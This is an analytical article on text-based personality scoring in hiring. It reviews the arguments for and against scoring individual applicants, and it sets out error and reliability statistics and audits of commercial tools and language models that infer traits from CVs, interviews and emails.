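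Applicants can also have a chatbot write their answers. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, admits that this raises more questions than research has answered. In his experience, applicants for highly skilled jobs who submit AI-written answers are weaker candidates, and their generic answers score badly. For low-skill jobs, he thinks such answers might be good enough to hide a lack of basic language skills.

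Campion's main argument is that software is consistent. It applies the same rule to every applicant, whereas a tired recruiter may skip a paragraph. Employers can also keep the names of schools and past employers out of the data, and they can look up how much weight each feature carries, which they can't do with a recruiter. Campion thinks an HR manager could understand even thousands of language features in a couple of hours.

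Software trained on human ratings can be more consistent than the raters. Campion puts the correlation between human raters at about .60. Each rater's score reflects both a judgement the raters share and that rater's own quirks. A program that learned only the shared part, and learned it exactly, would correlate with each rater at about .77, the square root of .60. However, the program would also learn any prejudice that all the raters share. Campion accepts that a model will reflect bias in its training data, but he argues that researchers should presume past decisions to be unbiased until evidence shows otherwise, because a difference between groups may reflect a real difference in skill.

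Supporters of this view set conditions. In a review introducing a special issue of *Personnel Psychology*, Campion and Campion (2023) advise employers to check that a score predicts job performance, not only that it matches human ratings. They also want employers to check for subgroup differences every time, and to prefer a simple method when a complex one adds little, because candidates, managers and courts will ask what the software measures. For personality scores taken from application text, they require evidence of construct validity, meaning that the score measures the trait it names. In an article for managers, *Impact of machine learning on personnel selection*, Campion and Campion (2024) concluded that adopting machine learning was probably a matter of "when, rather than if".

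Most of the evidence behind that confidence is about skills and work experience. Campion is more careful about personality, saying that machine scores can correlate with questionnaire scores but that nobody has yet shown they predict job performance. He also advises against letting untrained staff score applicants with a language model, and he warns employers that a vendor's assurances won't protect them if an applicant challenges the procedure. A company that wants its own model needs data on at least several hundred past candidates, and preferably many thousands. A recruiter who pastes a CV into a chatbot and asks for five trait scores does not meet these standards, and neither does an employer who buys a "match score" without checking it.

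A score can be worth using even if it is wrong about some applicants. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places and 50 of them would do the job well. Picking at random would give about 10 good hires. Campion reports that machine-learning assessments, mostly of skills, correlate with job performance at about .20. Picking the top 20 on a score of that quality would give about 12. Two extra good hires in every 20 are worth a lot to a company that hires thousands, and they also mean it rejects two fewer capable people.

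### No decisions about individuals

The same example is less encouraging for the applicants. The company still rejects 38 of the 50 people who would have done well. With only 20 places, it had to reject at least 30 of the 50, but a capable person rejected because of a wrong score gains nothing from the company's better average. The company also never learns of the mistake, because the person never works there.

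Opponents of using personality scores to make decisions about individual applicants argue that the scores contain too much error. Sapia's correlation of .37 is only slightly above the .33 that IBM reported, and at that level the software would still put nearly four in ten applicants in the wrong half for a trait. Language models have not removed the problem. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* describes their accuracy in earlier studies as modest, though better with interviews, and *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found limited agreement with questionnaire scores for most methods.

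Rhea and colleagues make the most detailed case about instability. Their team included computer scientists, an industrial psychologist, a sociologist and the investigative journalist Hilke Schellmann. They tested the vendors' own assumptions and set aside the old argument about whether personality is real and measurable. A vendor that accepts either a CV or a LinkedIn profile assumes that both will give the same person roughly the same scores, so a product that doesn't do this fails by the vendor's own standard. Rhea and colleagues found that Humantic AI and Crystal both failed in this way and concluded that neither was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions.

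They also consider such instability unfair to the applicant, because something irrelevant to the job can decide the outcome. They mention an earlier test by Schellmann, in which automated phone interview software gave her an English competence score although she had spoken only German or Chinese.

Some industrial psychologists have been cautious for much longer. In their 1965 review, Guion and Gottier concluded that it was "difficult to advocate, with a clear conscience" most uses of personality measures in employment decisions. In 2016, Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues complained that new tools for spotting talent "often bamboozle recruiters" who pay no attention to whether the tools predict anything. Campion co-wrote a 2007 article on reconsidering personality tests in selection, and he still says self-reported personality has a weak record of predicting performance. He and the sceptics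 therefore have a similar view of the questionnaires, but they disagree about software. Campion hopes it may do better by avoiding faking and poor self-knowledge, while the sceptics see little reason to expect much from software that learns to imitate those questionnaires.

Opponents also worry that the errors affect some groups more than others. Answer length is one example. Campion and Campion observe that human scorers often give longer answers higher ratings, and argue that this may be legitimate because candidates with more skills have more to describe. But an applicant with dyslexia, or one writing in a second language, may write less for reasons unrelated to skill.

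The traits themselves can be a problem for disabled applicants. The chatbot that Dukanovic and Krpan tested divides neuroticism into anxiety, depression and emotional stability, so an employer who marks applicants down for a high score may be penalising symptoms of mental illness. Polli, Kassir and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Science as a New People Science for the Future of Work*, criticise conventional hiring tests for treating one set of traits as best for every job, although differences in sociability, attention and mood are normal. Most of these researchers worked for pymetrics, which sells hiring assessments based on behaviour, and they would replace CVs and self-report questionnaires with such assessments, not with scores from text. Campion lists the effect of automated scoring on disabled candidates among the questions that still need research.

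An applicant who gets a bad score usually can't do anything about it. *When algorithms evaluate people* notes that the criteria in AI video interviews are often opaque and that applicants get no feedback. Rhea and colleagues write that job seekers rarely have a choice about automated screening and employers typically don't tell them about it. Campion's point about inspecting the weights doesn't help applicants, because only the employer can inspect them. An applicant with a score of 38 for extraversion can't ask which sentences lowered it, or explain that she was describing a funeral. Bogen and Rieke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, have called for independent evaluations of hiring algorithms and said that vendors and employers must become "dramatically" more transparent for such evaluations to be possible.

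Some in this camp leave open whether such scores could ever be acceptable. Rhea and colleagues, who tested two products on 94 technical graduate students at one university, suggest that employers use their method when deciding what to buy. They say that even a stable tool would need evidence that it is valid for hiring, which is close to what Campion and Campion ask for. A permanent ban needs reasons that would still hold if the software improved, for example that people looking for work can't freely refuse the test, or that an employer has no business knowing how anxious an applicant is even if the score is correct.

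### Averages over groups only

In her 2016 test of Receptiviti's service, Golbeck suggested that the relative scores of groups might hold up despite the large individual errors, and wrote that this "may be sufficient for many applications". She was writing about personality prediction in general, not HR, and did not apply this remark to employees.

Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, so if one person's score is typically off by 10 points, the average for 100 people is typically off by about 1 point. A tool with a reliability of .85, which falls between Nunnally and Bernstein's two thresholds, would therefore be reliable enough to compare two departments but not to choose between two applicants.

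Researchers already use text-based scores this way on people at work. Calefato and Lanubile describe studies that estimate software developers' personalities from their written messages, for example to see whether personality varies with how much they contribute to the Apache project. A wrong score for one developer makes the result slightly less precise, but the developer loses nothing.

Companies have similar uses for averages. Polli and colleagues cite the management scholar Kristof, who suggested measuring an organisation's culture by combining its members' perceptions of it. They object that employees may feel pressure to repeat the company's official mission. An average from ordinary work messages might avoid that, but the company would have to read the messages, and employees who knew might write differently.

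A groups-only rule would let a company compare the average agreeableness of its sales and support departments, or track one department's average through a reorganisation. It would not allow the "personality match" that OrangeHRM offered between a candidate and a team, because that requires a score for the candidate. It would also need a minimum group size, since the average of three people reveals a good deal about each of them.

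Supporters of individual scoring can object that an average is informative only because the scores behind it are, so an employer who trusts the average has no reason to ignore the scores. The usual reply is that one score contains too little information to justify a decision about a person, and that scores become useful only when many are combined. But combining scores helps only if their errors are mostly random. Haber's study found that the same formula rated people as less open on company wikis than on Twitter. A department that writes mainly on wikis could therefore look less open than one that writes mainly email, however many people the company included.

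### The questions that divide them

Six questions separate the three positions, and the answers would move them in different ways.

1. How wrong is one person's score? If the errors were small, opponents of individual decisions would lose their most common argument, and people who accept only averages would lose their main reason for stopping there. Large errors weaken the case for scoring applicants but don't end it, because a weak score can still benefit an employer who hires thousands.

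2. Does a person get the same score from a different tool or document? If not, scoring applicants fails on its own supporters' terms, since they accept that an unreliable measure can't predict performance. Stable scores would answer the objection that Rhea and colleagues raised, but software can also be consistently wrong.

3. Does the score predict performance in the job? This matters most to those who want validated use, because they made it a condition. Good evidence would strengthen their case considerably and leave opponents relying on fairness and contestability. Without it, Campion's own rules give an employer no reason to use personality scores in hiring. The groups-only view hardly depends on the answer.

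4. Do the scores put some groups at a disadvantage? A gap that the job doesn't explain would strengthen the case against individual decisions. It would also make averages less trustworthy, since a department with many second-language writers might score lower for that reason alone. If the software turned out to produce smaller gaps than recruiters do, the case for validated use would gain, because the recruiters are what it would replace.

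5. Would any objection remain if the scores were accurate? If so, no validation study can justify individual decisions, and an objection to reading employees' messages would rule out averages as well. If not, opposition to individual scoring becomes a demand for better evidence, which its supporters could in principle meet.

6. Do the errors cancel in an average? If they are mostly random, the groups-only view stands even when individual scores are poor. If whole groups share the same error, adding more people doesn't help, and a company comparing its departments may only be measuring what kinds of documents they write.

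## How wrong one person's score is

Researchers usually report the accuracy of text-based scores as a mean absolute error (MAE), a correlation, or both. The same model often has an error that looks good and a correlation that looks poor. This happens because people's questionnaire scores don't vary much, so even guessing the average for everyone is rarely far off.

### Errors on tweets and Facebook posts

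Golbeck and colleagues reported average errors of 9.9% to 13.8% of the scale for 167 Facebook users, using M5′Rules, the better of their two algorithms. The group's Twitter model, from the same year, had average errors of up to about 18%. They wrote that they could predict a Facebook user's score to within about a tenth of its actual value, but that margin is an average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 11 points on a 100-point scale means that about four people in ten are off by more than 11 points, and one in twenty by more than 27.

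By the same reasoning, IBM's MAE of .12 means that one person in twenty got a score that was off by more than 29 points out of 100. Its average correlation of .33 was respectable for its time. Hickman and colleagues compare it with two academic studies of social media posts, whose best averages were .35 and .39. But they also report lower correlations for IBM's service by length of text, from .21 with 600 words to at most .26 with 3,000. Most applicants' written answers are probably nearer 600 words than 3,000.

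Golbeck's test of Receptiviti on four sets of social media posts found larger errors, mostly 15% to 30%, with a mean absolute error of 36% for openness. The service's scores correlated weakly with the questionnaire results, and having more than 2,000 words from a person did not improve accuracy. On four of the five traits, the service did worse than guessing the mean score for everyone.

Some of this may be a clerical error. In the largest sample, the average questionnaire scores for openness and neuroticism look swapped compared with those in the other samples. People usually rate themselves fairly high on openness and lower on neuroticism, so a swap would make good predictions for both traits look very inaccurate. Only the original data could confirm this. Even without those two traits, Receptiviti's predictions were less accurate than using the average score on at least two of the other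 three.

### Why a 12% error is easy to achieve

Among Golbeck and colleagues' Facebook users, the standard deviation of trait scores ranged from .14 for agreeableness to .21 for extraversion, on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the mean for everyone gives a mean absolute error of about 0.8 standard deviations, or roughly 13% of the scale when averaged over the five traits. The M5′Rules model's error averaged 11.5%.

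An algorithm can have a low MAE and still barely tell high scorers from low ones. Their other algorithm, Gaussian processes, had correlations of only .05 to .18, but its MAE averaged 11.8%. On extraversion and neuroticism, its MAE was lower than that of M5′Rules, whose correlations for those two traits were above .5.

These numbers don't fit together perfectly. With a standard deviation of .21, the baseline for extraversion should be about 17%, and a model with a correlation of .05 shouldn't reduce that to the reported 12.4%. The two figures may come from different people or different scales, so the 13% is only a rough baseline.

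For a calibrated model, the correlation determines how much the text reduces the error:

error with the text = error without the text × √(1 − r²)

At a correlation of .33, √(1 − r²) is .94. IBM's mean absolute error of .12 therefore implies that guessing the mean for everyone would be off by about 12.7 points in 100, and reading people's tweets reduced that to 12.0. A correlation of .50 would cut the error by 13% compared with guessing the mean, and halving it would take a correlation of .87.

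Accuracy percentages have a similar weakness when software sorts people into "high" and "low". Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked five language models whether a trait was present or absent in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Their cut-off classed 2,512 of the 14,221 Reddit texts as conscientious, so a program that always answered "absent" would be correct for 82% of the texts. The 85% accuracy that Crystal and Humantic AI advertise may reflect no more skill than that.

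### One applicant

The woman who wrote about an angry customer scored 71 for conscientiousness. Suppose this is a percentile and the software's scores correlate at .33 with questionnaire scores. Suppose also that questionnaire scores run from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, which is in the middle of the range for Golbeck's Facebook users.

Before anyone reads her answer, the best guess for her questionnaire score is the average, 3.5, with a 95% range of ±1.37 points, or about 2.1 to 4.9. The 71st percentile is 0.55 standard deviations above average, but because the correlation is .33, the estimate should rise by only a third of that, or 0.13 points. The new estimate is 3.63, with a 95% range of ±1.30 points, or about 2.3 to 4.9. There is still a 42% chance that her questionnaire score is below average, which a recruiter who sees a 71 beside her name is unlikely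 to realize.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer keeps the fifth with the highest text-based scores for a trait. About 35% of those 200 people would also be in the top fifth by questionnaire, compared with 20% if the employer had chosen at random. But about 31% of them would be below average on the trait. If the employer instead rejected the fifth with the lowest scores, about 31% of the people rejected would be above average.

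Most products also report several traits. If the software scores five independent traits and puts 61% of people in the correct half for each, it gets all five right for about one applicant in twelve.

### IBM's service on interview transcripts

IBM's figure of .33 came from tweets, but an employer needs to know how well the service works on interviews. In the test by Hickman and colleagues, its five correlations with the speakers' self-reports averaged only about .05, ranging from -.20 for neuroticism to .18 for openness. The videos contained perhaps 450 words each. If the service worked as well on speech as on tweets, its correlation on that much text should have been nearly .2, by the figures for text length. So the short recordings probably explain only part of the shortfall, and the model also seems to transfer poorly from tweets to spoken stories.

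The neuroticism scores also had the wrong relationship to conscientiousness. In the speakers' own questionnaires, more neurotic people described themselves as less conscientious (a correlation of -.51). In IBM's scores the correlation was +.70, so the service tended to rate the same people as both anxious and well organised. The researchers repeatedly checked the documentation to make sure they weren't reading the scale backwards. They also asked IBM for the correlations between traits in its own validation studies. IBM declined to provide them, said that neuroticism scores sometimes didn't align with the others, and promised a correction in a later update.

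IBM's scores also varied little. The standard deviation of its conscientiousness scores was .25, compared with 1.09 for the self-reports. A model should produce a narrow spread when it has little information. Percentiles hide this because they stretch small differences over a range from 0 to 100. In this sample, the 50th and 71st percentiles for conscientiousness were about .14 points apart, while speakers' self-reports typically differed from the average by about a point.

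A single observer who watched the videos did no better than IBM's service on three of the five traits. One observer's ratings correlated with self-reports at .13 for agreeableness and .10 for openness, slightly below IBM's scores, and at .05 for conscientiousness, the same as IBM's. Observers did much better on extraversion (.18 against .06) and neuroticism (.22 against -.20). Hickman and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which strangers' ratings correlated with self-reports at .29 for extraversion and .23 for conscientiousness. An employer could argue that software is no worse than a stranger's first impression on some traits. But on conscientiousness, which many employers care about most, both were close to useless in this study. Calefato and Lanubile ran ready-made tools on software developers' emails, and those scores also disagreed with self-reports.

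### Models trained on applicants' own answers

Sapia's model was trained on applicants' own interview answers, the best conditions of any model in this literature. Dai and colleagues found an average correlation of .37, ranging from .28 for agreeableness to .45 for openness. Two of them had reached .39 with an earlier model on similar data. The samples were large. The one for conscientiousness had more than 12,000 applicants, a tenth of whom were held back for testing, so the correlation of .41 for that trait is unlikely to be off by more than about .05.

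Better language processing made little difference. Counting words and topics gave an average correlation of .33, and the GloVe word vectors that IBM also used gave .34. The additional training on interview answers raised it to .37. Dai and colleagues note that psychologists often treat about .40 as the upper limit for correlations between personality and behaviour, though three of the traits they studied exceeded it. If that limit also holds for text, better software is unlikely to be much more accurate.

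A small average error could be misleading in hiring because applicants tend to rate themselves similarly. The applicants' self-ratings for conscientiousness averaged 4.31, with a standard deviation of .43, presumably because few people applying for a job admit to being careless. Assuming a scale from 1 to 5, a program that gave every applicant a score of 4.31 would be off by about .34 points on average, or less than 9% of the scale. A calibrated model with a correlation of .41 would reduce the average error to about .31 points.

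The model also introduced an error related to how much an applicant wrote. Text length had almost no correlation with self-rated emotionality (.02) but a small one with the model's rating (.13), and this error works against an applicant whatever her actual temperament.

### Language models on real interviews

Recruiters who paste a text into a chatbot are using a model with no such training. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested that approach on research interviews with American adults, mostly about stressful events and how they coped. Of 555 people, 518 had complete answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words, far more than a typical application.

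GPT-4.1 mini did best, with a correlation of .25 for conscientiousness. No model exceeded .15 on any other trait, and the average errors were mostly above one full point on the five-point scale. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. When Zhu and colleagues ran the related GPT-4o mini three times, its trait scores agreed closely (.81 to 1.00), so running a model again wouldn't correct its errors either. Given only about 100 words, GPT-4o mini had correlations below .06 for most traits, so scores based on short cover letters may be just as poor.

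All the models rated too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious. Roughly 100 people in the sample belonged in the top band for these traits, and the models put nearly 300 more there. On Facebook posts, GPT-4 had instead rated people lower on both traits than they rated themselves. An employer can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the bias changes with the people and the kind of text.

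The same research group then tried training models on the interviews, but *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* reported no correlation above .26, even after fine-tuning. In October 2026 the group published *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, which reported much better results for one method, but prompting still did poorly. GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, reached a correlation of .16 for conscientiousness and -.09 for extraversion. Its average error was more than 1.4 points for both conscientiousness and agreeableness. Guessing the mean score for everyone would have done better, because the average error of that method can't exceed the standard deviation, which was 1.30 for conscientiousness and 1.13 for agreeableness.

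Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 414 of the interviews changed the results. On the remaining 104 people, the two training runs reached correlations of .69 and .72 for conscientiousness, .63 for agreeableness in both runs, and just over .40 for neuroticism. The correlation for extraversion was .39 in one run and .17 in the other. The openness predictions were useless, with slightly negative correlations of -.09 and -.14.

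A correlation of .7 is far above anything else in this field. One reason to doubt that an employer would get it is that results on these interviews have varied widely. In 2025 the group used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, with a regression and got a correlation of .07 for conscientiousness. In 2026 the same model and type of regression gave .48 on the same interviews. Chance differences between test groups of about 100 people could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. The regression's average correlation also fell with more data, from .31 after training on 82 people to .27 after training on 414. The researchers suggest that an untuned setting in the regression may be partly responsible.

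The mixture of people is another reason. The interviews came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other local adults, and each study asked different questions. A model could learn to recognise a firefighter from talk of emergency calls and then predict the average score for firefighters. If the five groups differed in conscientiousness, that alone would produce a correlation, even if the model detected no differences between individuals within a group. This is a guess, though the researchers warn that the findings may not carry over to any single population. Applicants for one job all answer the same questions, so a model could not use this shortcut.

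Even if the correlation of .7 is sound, the 95% range around a predicted conscientiousness score is about ±1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, partly because the questionnaire scores were unusually spread out. The researchers write that nobody should use the models for high-stakes decisions without proper validation and human review.

Some tests of prompting have found better results. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people each had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked questions written to bring out particular traits, such as what they do after an exhausting day. A second copy of the model then scored each person's chats together. The correlations between its scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. With only 33 people, the true correlation for extraversion could be anywhere from about .30 to .77. Participants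 rated the two profiles equally accurate, but this is weak evidence because people may well accept a flattering or vague description of themselves. The correlations were probably higher partly because of the questions, since an interviewer who asks about personality learns more about it than a recruiter reading a CV.

The test closest to an actual job application is one by Derner and colleagues, which Di Cursi and colleagues describe in their review. In it, 155 Czech participants each wrote four texts of about 200 words, including a cover letter, and GPT-4 rated each writer low, medium or high on each trait. It rarely chose "low", and it was less accurate than both the participants' partners and outside raters. Di Cursi and colleagues got similar results in their own tests of five models, none of which beat the strongest methods that predate large language models.

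The table repeats the calculation for the customer service applicant using the correlations found in these studies. It assumes the same scale in every row, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so that the rows are comparable.

| Correlation with questionnaire | Where it comes from | 95% range for one person | Top fifth by text who are in the true top fifth | Bottom fifth by text who are above average |
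|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No text | ±1.37 | 20% | 50% |
| .16 | GPT-5 mini with a prompt, best trait | ±1.35 | 27% | 41% |
| .21 | IBM's service, 600 words | ±1.34 | 29% | 38% |
| .33 | IBM's service, tweets | ±1.30 | 35% | 31% |
| .37 | Sapia's model, average | ±1.27 | 37% | 29% |
| .70 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, best trait | ±0.98 | 56% | 10% |

### How good the yardstick is

All these figures use questionnaire scores as the true values, but questionnaires also measure personality imperfectly. Some of the gap between a text-based score and a questionnaire score must therefore come from error in the questionnaire.

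Psychologists can estimate how much of the mismatch between text scores and questionnaires comes from random error in the questionnaire. Even a perfect measure of a trait would correlate at less than 1 with an unreliable questionnaire. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability corrects for this. The self-report scales in the study by Hickman and colleagues had an average reliability of .88, which would raise a correlation of .33 to .35. With a reliability of only .70, it would rise to .39, and about 38% of the people in the top fifth by text would belong there, instead of 35%.

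The correction makes more difference in the interview studies, because a questionnaire with two items per trait is imprecise. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* reports reliabilities from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. GPT-5 mini's correlation of .16 for conscientiousness would rise only to .19, but a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa would go from .26 to .39 for openness, about as good as Sapia's average. The short questionnaire therefore explains part of the weak results for openness, but not the correlations that are close to zero or negative.

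A questionnaire is also much more precise than the software. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .88 and a standard deviation of 0.7, random error gives a person's score a 95% range of about ±0.5 points, compared with ±1.3 for the text-based score in the applicant's example.

Correcting for random error does not correct for self-flattery or poor self-knowledge, so the software could sometimes be right when the questionnaire is wrong. If so, its scores should agree better with other people's ratings than with the questionnaire. Hickman and colleagues had observer ratings for the same speakers, and IBM's scores agreed with them no better than with the questionnaire. The correlation was .20 for agreeableness, below .10 for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and again negative for neuroticism. The observers were strangers, and ratings from friends or colleagues would be a better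 test.

Hickman and colleagues note that a model trained on self-reports compounds the faults of those reports, and suggest training on ratings from coworkers and family members instead. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* calls validation against a questionnaire "inherently circular" because nobody can observe a person's true personality directly.

The objection to judging the software against self-reports applies to the good results too, because Sapia's .37 and the .7 for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini are correlations with self-reports. A vendor who rejects the questionnaire because applicants can't be trusted to describe themselves also loses the main evidence that the software measures personality, and has to find another measure that agrees with the software's scores.

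## Whether the score depends on the tool and the document

Employers can check whether a score is consistent without using a questionnaire. If software scores a candidate's CV one day and her LinkedIn profile the next, any large gap between the results comes from the software or the documents, because her personality won't have changed overnight.

Psychologists usually treat a score as a true value plus an error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, so a reliability of .80 means that a fifth of the variation is error. Researchers often estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results.

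Nunnally and Bernstein set reliability thresholds of .80 for comparing groups and .90, or preferably .95, for decisions about individuals. A choice between two applicants needs the higher standard because the gap between their scores contains the errors of both. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of .80, one in twenty pairs of equally conscientious people would get scores more than 12 points apart. The same proportion would get scores more than about 9 points apart at a reliability of .90, and about 6 points apart at .95.

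A shortlist has the same problem. Suppose an employer picks the 20 highest scorers out of 100 and then measures everyone again. At a reliability of .80, about 13 of them would be in the top 20 again. At .90, which just meets the standard for individuals, about 15 would, and at .95 about 16 or 17.

### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea and colleagues ran their audit between November 2020 and September 2021. They recruited 94 graduate students in data science, engineering and computing at New York University, of whom 92 gave a LinkedIn address, 89 a CV and 32 a Twitter name. They paid about $3,000 for subscriptions and ran the CVs and profiles through both products, changing one thing at a time where they could. A week after they started, Humantic AI noticed and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, and they can't rule out that the company changed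 something afterwards.

For each trait, the researchers compared the software's first ranking of the students with its second. They counted a trait as stable if the two rankings correlated at .90 or more. They also checked whether one kind of document generally produced higher scores than another. Crystal gives four DISC scores, which add up to 100. Humantic AI gives four DISC scores and five Big Five scores, each from 0 to 10. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among each product's traits.

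| What changed between the two scorings | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same CV, scored again at once) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing (same CV, scored a month later) | 1.00 | .96 to 1.00 |
| File type of the CV | .82 to .92 | .98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the CV | not tested | .08 to .69 |
| LinkedIn profile in place of the CV | .23 to .53 | .09 to .39 |
| LinkedIn profile, seven to ten months later | .53 to .87 | .22 to .77 |
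| Twitter account, seven to nine months later | not offered | 1.00 |

Crystal gives the cleanest comparison of CVs with LinkedIn profiles, because the researchers scored both on the same day, within two weeks of receiving them. The correlations between the two sets of scores were .23 for dominance, .36 for conscientiousness, .51 for steadiness and .53 for influence. With 86 students, the true correlation for dominance could plausibly be anywhere from about .02 to .42, well below .90.

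Humantic AI did worse, although its two scorings were four months apart. The correlation for extraversion was .12. If the 100 applicants in the earlier example sent CVs, about five of the top 20 for extraversion would also be in the top 20 by their LinkedIn profiles, compared with four in a random draw. To remove the time gap, the researchers also compared LinkedIn profiles with the students' original CVs, which they had scored in the same period. These correlations were higher, at .18 to .71, but 57 of the 84 CVs mentioned LinkedIn, and Humantic AI appears to copy information from a LinkedIn profile when it finds the address. For the 27 students whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations ran from -.31 to .30.

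Humantic AI's median extraversion score was also higher for LinkedIn profiles (6.4 out of 10) than for the same students' CVs (4.1). Both products let a recruiter rank people whose scores come from different sources, so a candidate found on LinkedIn could score about two points higher on extraversion than an equally outgoing candidate who sent a CV.

Adding a LinkedIn address to the top of a CV had a similar effect. Humantic AI's median score for extraversion rose from 4.1 to 6.4, and its new ranking of the students for that trait was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of .08). The researchers scored the two versions about two weeks apart, but the gap can't explain much of the change, because scores for unaltered CVs barely changed in a month.

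Crystal's scores changed with file type partly because they cluster. Nobody in the sample scored between 40 and 50 for steadiness, but many scored 20 to 30 or 55 to 65, so a small difference in how the software read a file could move someone from one cluster to the other. Two students scored around 30 for steadiness when the researchers pasted in their CVs as plain text and around 60 when they uploaded PDFs, while two others showed the reverse. Across all the students, the correlation between PDF and plain-text scores was .82 for dominance, .83 for influence, .92 for steadiness and .91 for conscientiousness. The last two met the minimum standard but not the preferred one.

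When the same text was scored again a month later, Crystal's scores were identical and Humantic AI's were nearly so. This is the easiest test to pass, since a fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same input, but it shows that the large differences came from the documents and not from random behaviour in the software. Humantic AI's scores from Twitter were perfectly stable over at least seven months, which is harder to interpret. The software may have stored its earlier answer, but this is a guess.

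Low agreement between two documents also limits how accurate the scores can be. If a CV and a LinkedIn profile were equally good sources and their errors were unrelated, a correlation of .23 between their dominance scores would mean that neither score correlated with people's real dominance at more than .48. One document could be much better than the other, but then the vendor should tell employers which to use.

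Rhea and colleagues also looked at men, women, and native and non-native English speakers separately. Crystal's figures for steadiness and conscientiousness across file types fell below .90 in some of these groups, including women. When they rescored LinkedIn profiles after eight to ten months, the correlation for men was as low as .23. Humantic AI's scores for non-native speakers after a month were .95 for dominance and .93 for extraversion, just under the preferred standard, and two people's CVs accounted for the shortfall. These groups are small. For 33 people, a correlation of .93 is compatible with a true value between .87 and .97, so the audit can't show that the products are less reliable for non-native speakers.

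The students in the audit were similar to one another, which makes them harder to rank consistently, so a more varied group would probably have produced higher correlations. The researchers chose similar people deliberately, because applicants for one job are often alike. They didn't test the "match score" that recruiters see, or the written descriptions of candidates. Both companies may have changed their software since 2021, so an employer considering either product today would need to repeat the tests. The researchers published their code for that purpose.

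### Four tools on the same developers' emails

An employer who changes vendor needs to know whether the new tool would give the same people similar scores. Calefato and Lanubile tested this with emails from open-source developers at the Apache Software Foundation. They invited 1,000 developers who had each written at least 10,000 words on the project mailing lists to answer a 20-item Big Five questionnaire. Of the 61 who did, 50 gave usable answers. For each of the 50, the researchers collected about 31 emails and removed signatures, quoted replies and code, which left an average of 1,111 words.

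They ran the emails through four tools, all based on other kinds of writing. The first combined LIWC's word counts with Yarkoni's correlations, which came from blogs. IBM's Personality Insights was trained on tweets, Personality Recognizer, a research program, on nearly 2,500 student essays, and TwitPersonality on Facebook posts.

None of the tools' scores agreed with the developers' self-reports. The correlations ranged from -.33, for LIWC on extraversion, to .15, for TwitPersonality on agreeableness. Those for IBM's service ranged from -.16 to .02. The tools' scores didn't agree with one another either. The highest correlation between tools was .34, for LIWC and TwitPersonality on extraversion, and 18 of the 27 were negative. With only 50 people, a correlation has to be about .28 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the individual figures mean little. But the five correlations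 between IBM's scores and the self-reports averaged -.05, and they should have averaged about .33 if the service had worked as well on these emails as on tweets.

TwitPersonality gave all 50 developers the same neuroticism score. Such scores are perfectly consistent, but they can't help an employer distinguish between candidates on that trait. The tool's average error for neuroticism was .769 points, almost the same as the .767 of the most accurate tool. This is another case where average error makes a constant guess look reasonably accurate.

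A tool trained on social media can fail on workplace text. Many of the words its formula relies on rarely appear there, because people writing about a software fault seldom mention parties or relatives, and seldom swear. Without these words, the tool gives everyone a score near the average. Other words appear but mean something different. If a developer writes "kill the process" or "fatal error", a dictionary made for everyday English may wrongly count the words as signs that she is angry or upset. Her score then depends on how many crashes she has dealt with. Each tool also relies on different words and so makes different mistakes, which would explain why the tools disagree with one another as well as with the questionnaire.

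Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers cleaned the emails. They removed stop words, very common words such as "the", "of" and "I" that text-processing programs often discard. Yarkoni's correlations for openness depend heavily on articles, prepositions and pronouns, so the cleaning deleted much of what the openness formula counts. LIWC's average error for openness was 2.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, far worse than any other result in the test. The correlations may also have been lower because the questionnaire was short and some developers wrote in a second language. Calefato and Lanubile conclude that software engineering needs its own tools. Of the four they tested, only TwitPersonality could be retrained on new data.

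### Language models reading CVs

General language models were trained on a much wider range of text, including workplace writing and presumably many CVs, so they should have less trouble with vocabulary. In *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026) tested whether these models agree about the same CV. They collected CVs from 72 students at a large American university, who also answered a 30-item Big Five questionnaire. After removing names and contact details, they asked three models (gpt-oss-20B, GritLM-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) to label each student "high" or "low" on each trait.

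The researchers divided the questionnaire scores at the median, so half the students should be high on each trait and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The models were right 44% to 63% of the time, and the best result was gpt-oss-20B's for extraversion.

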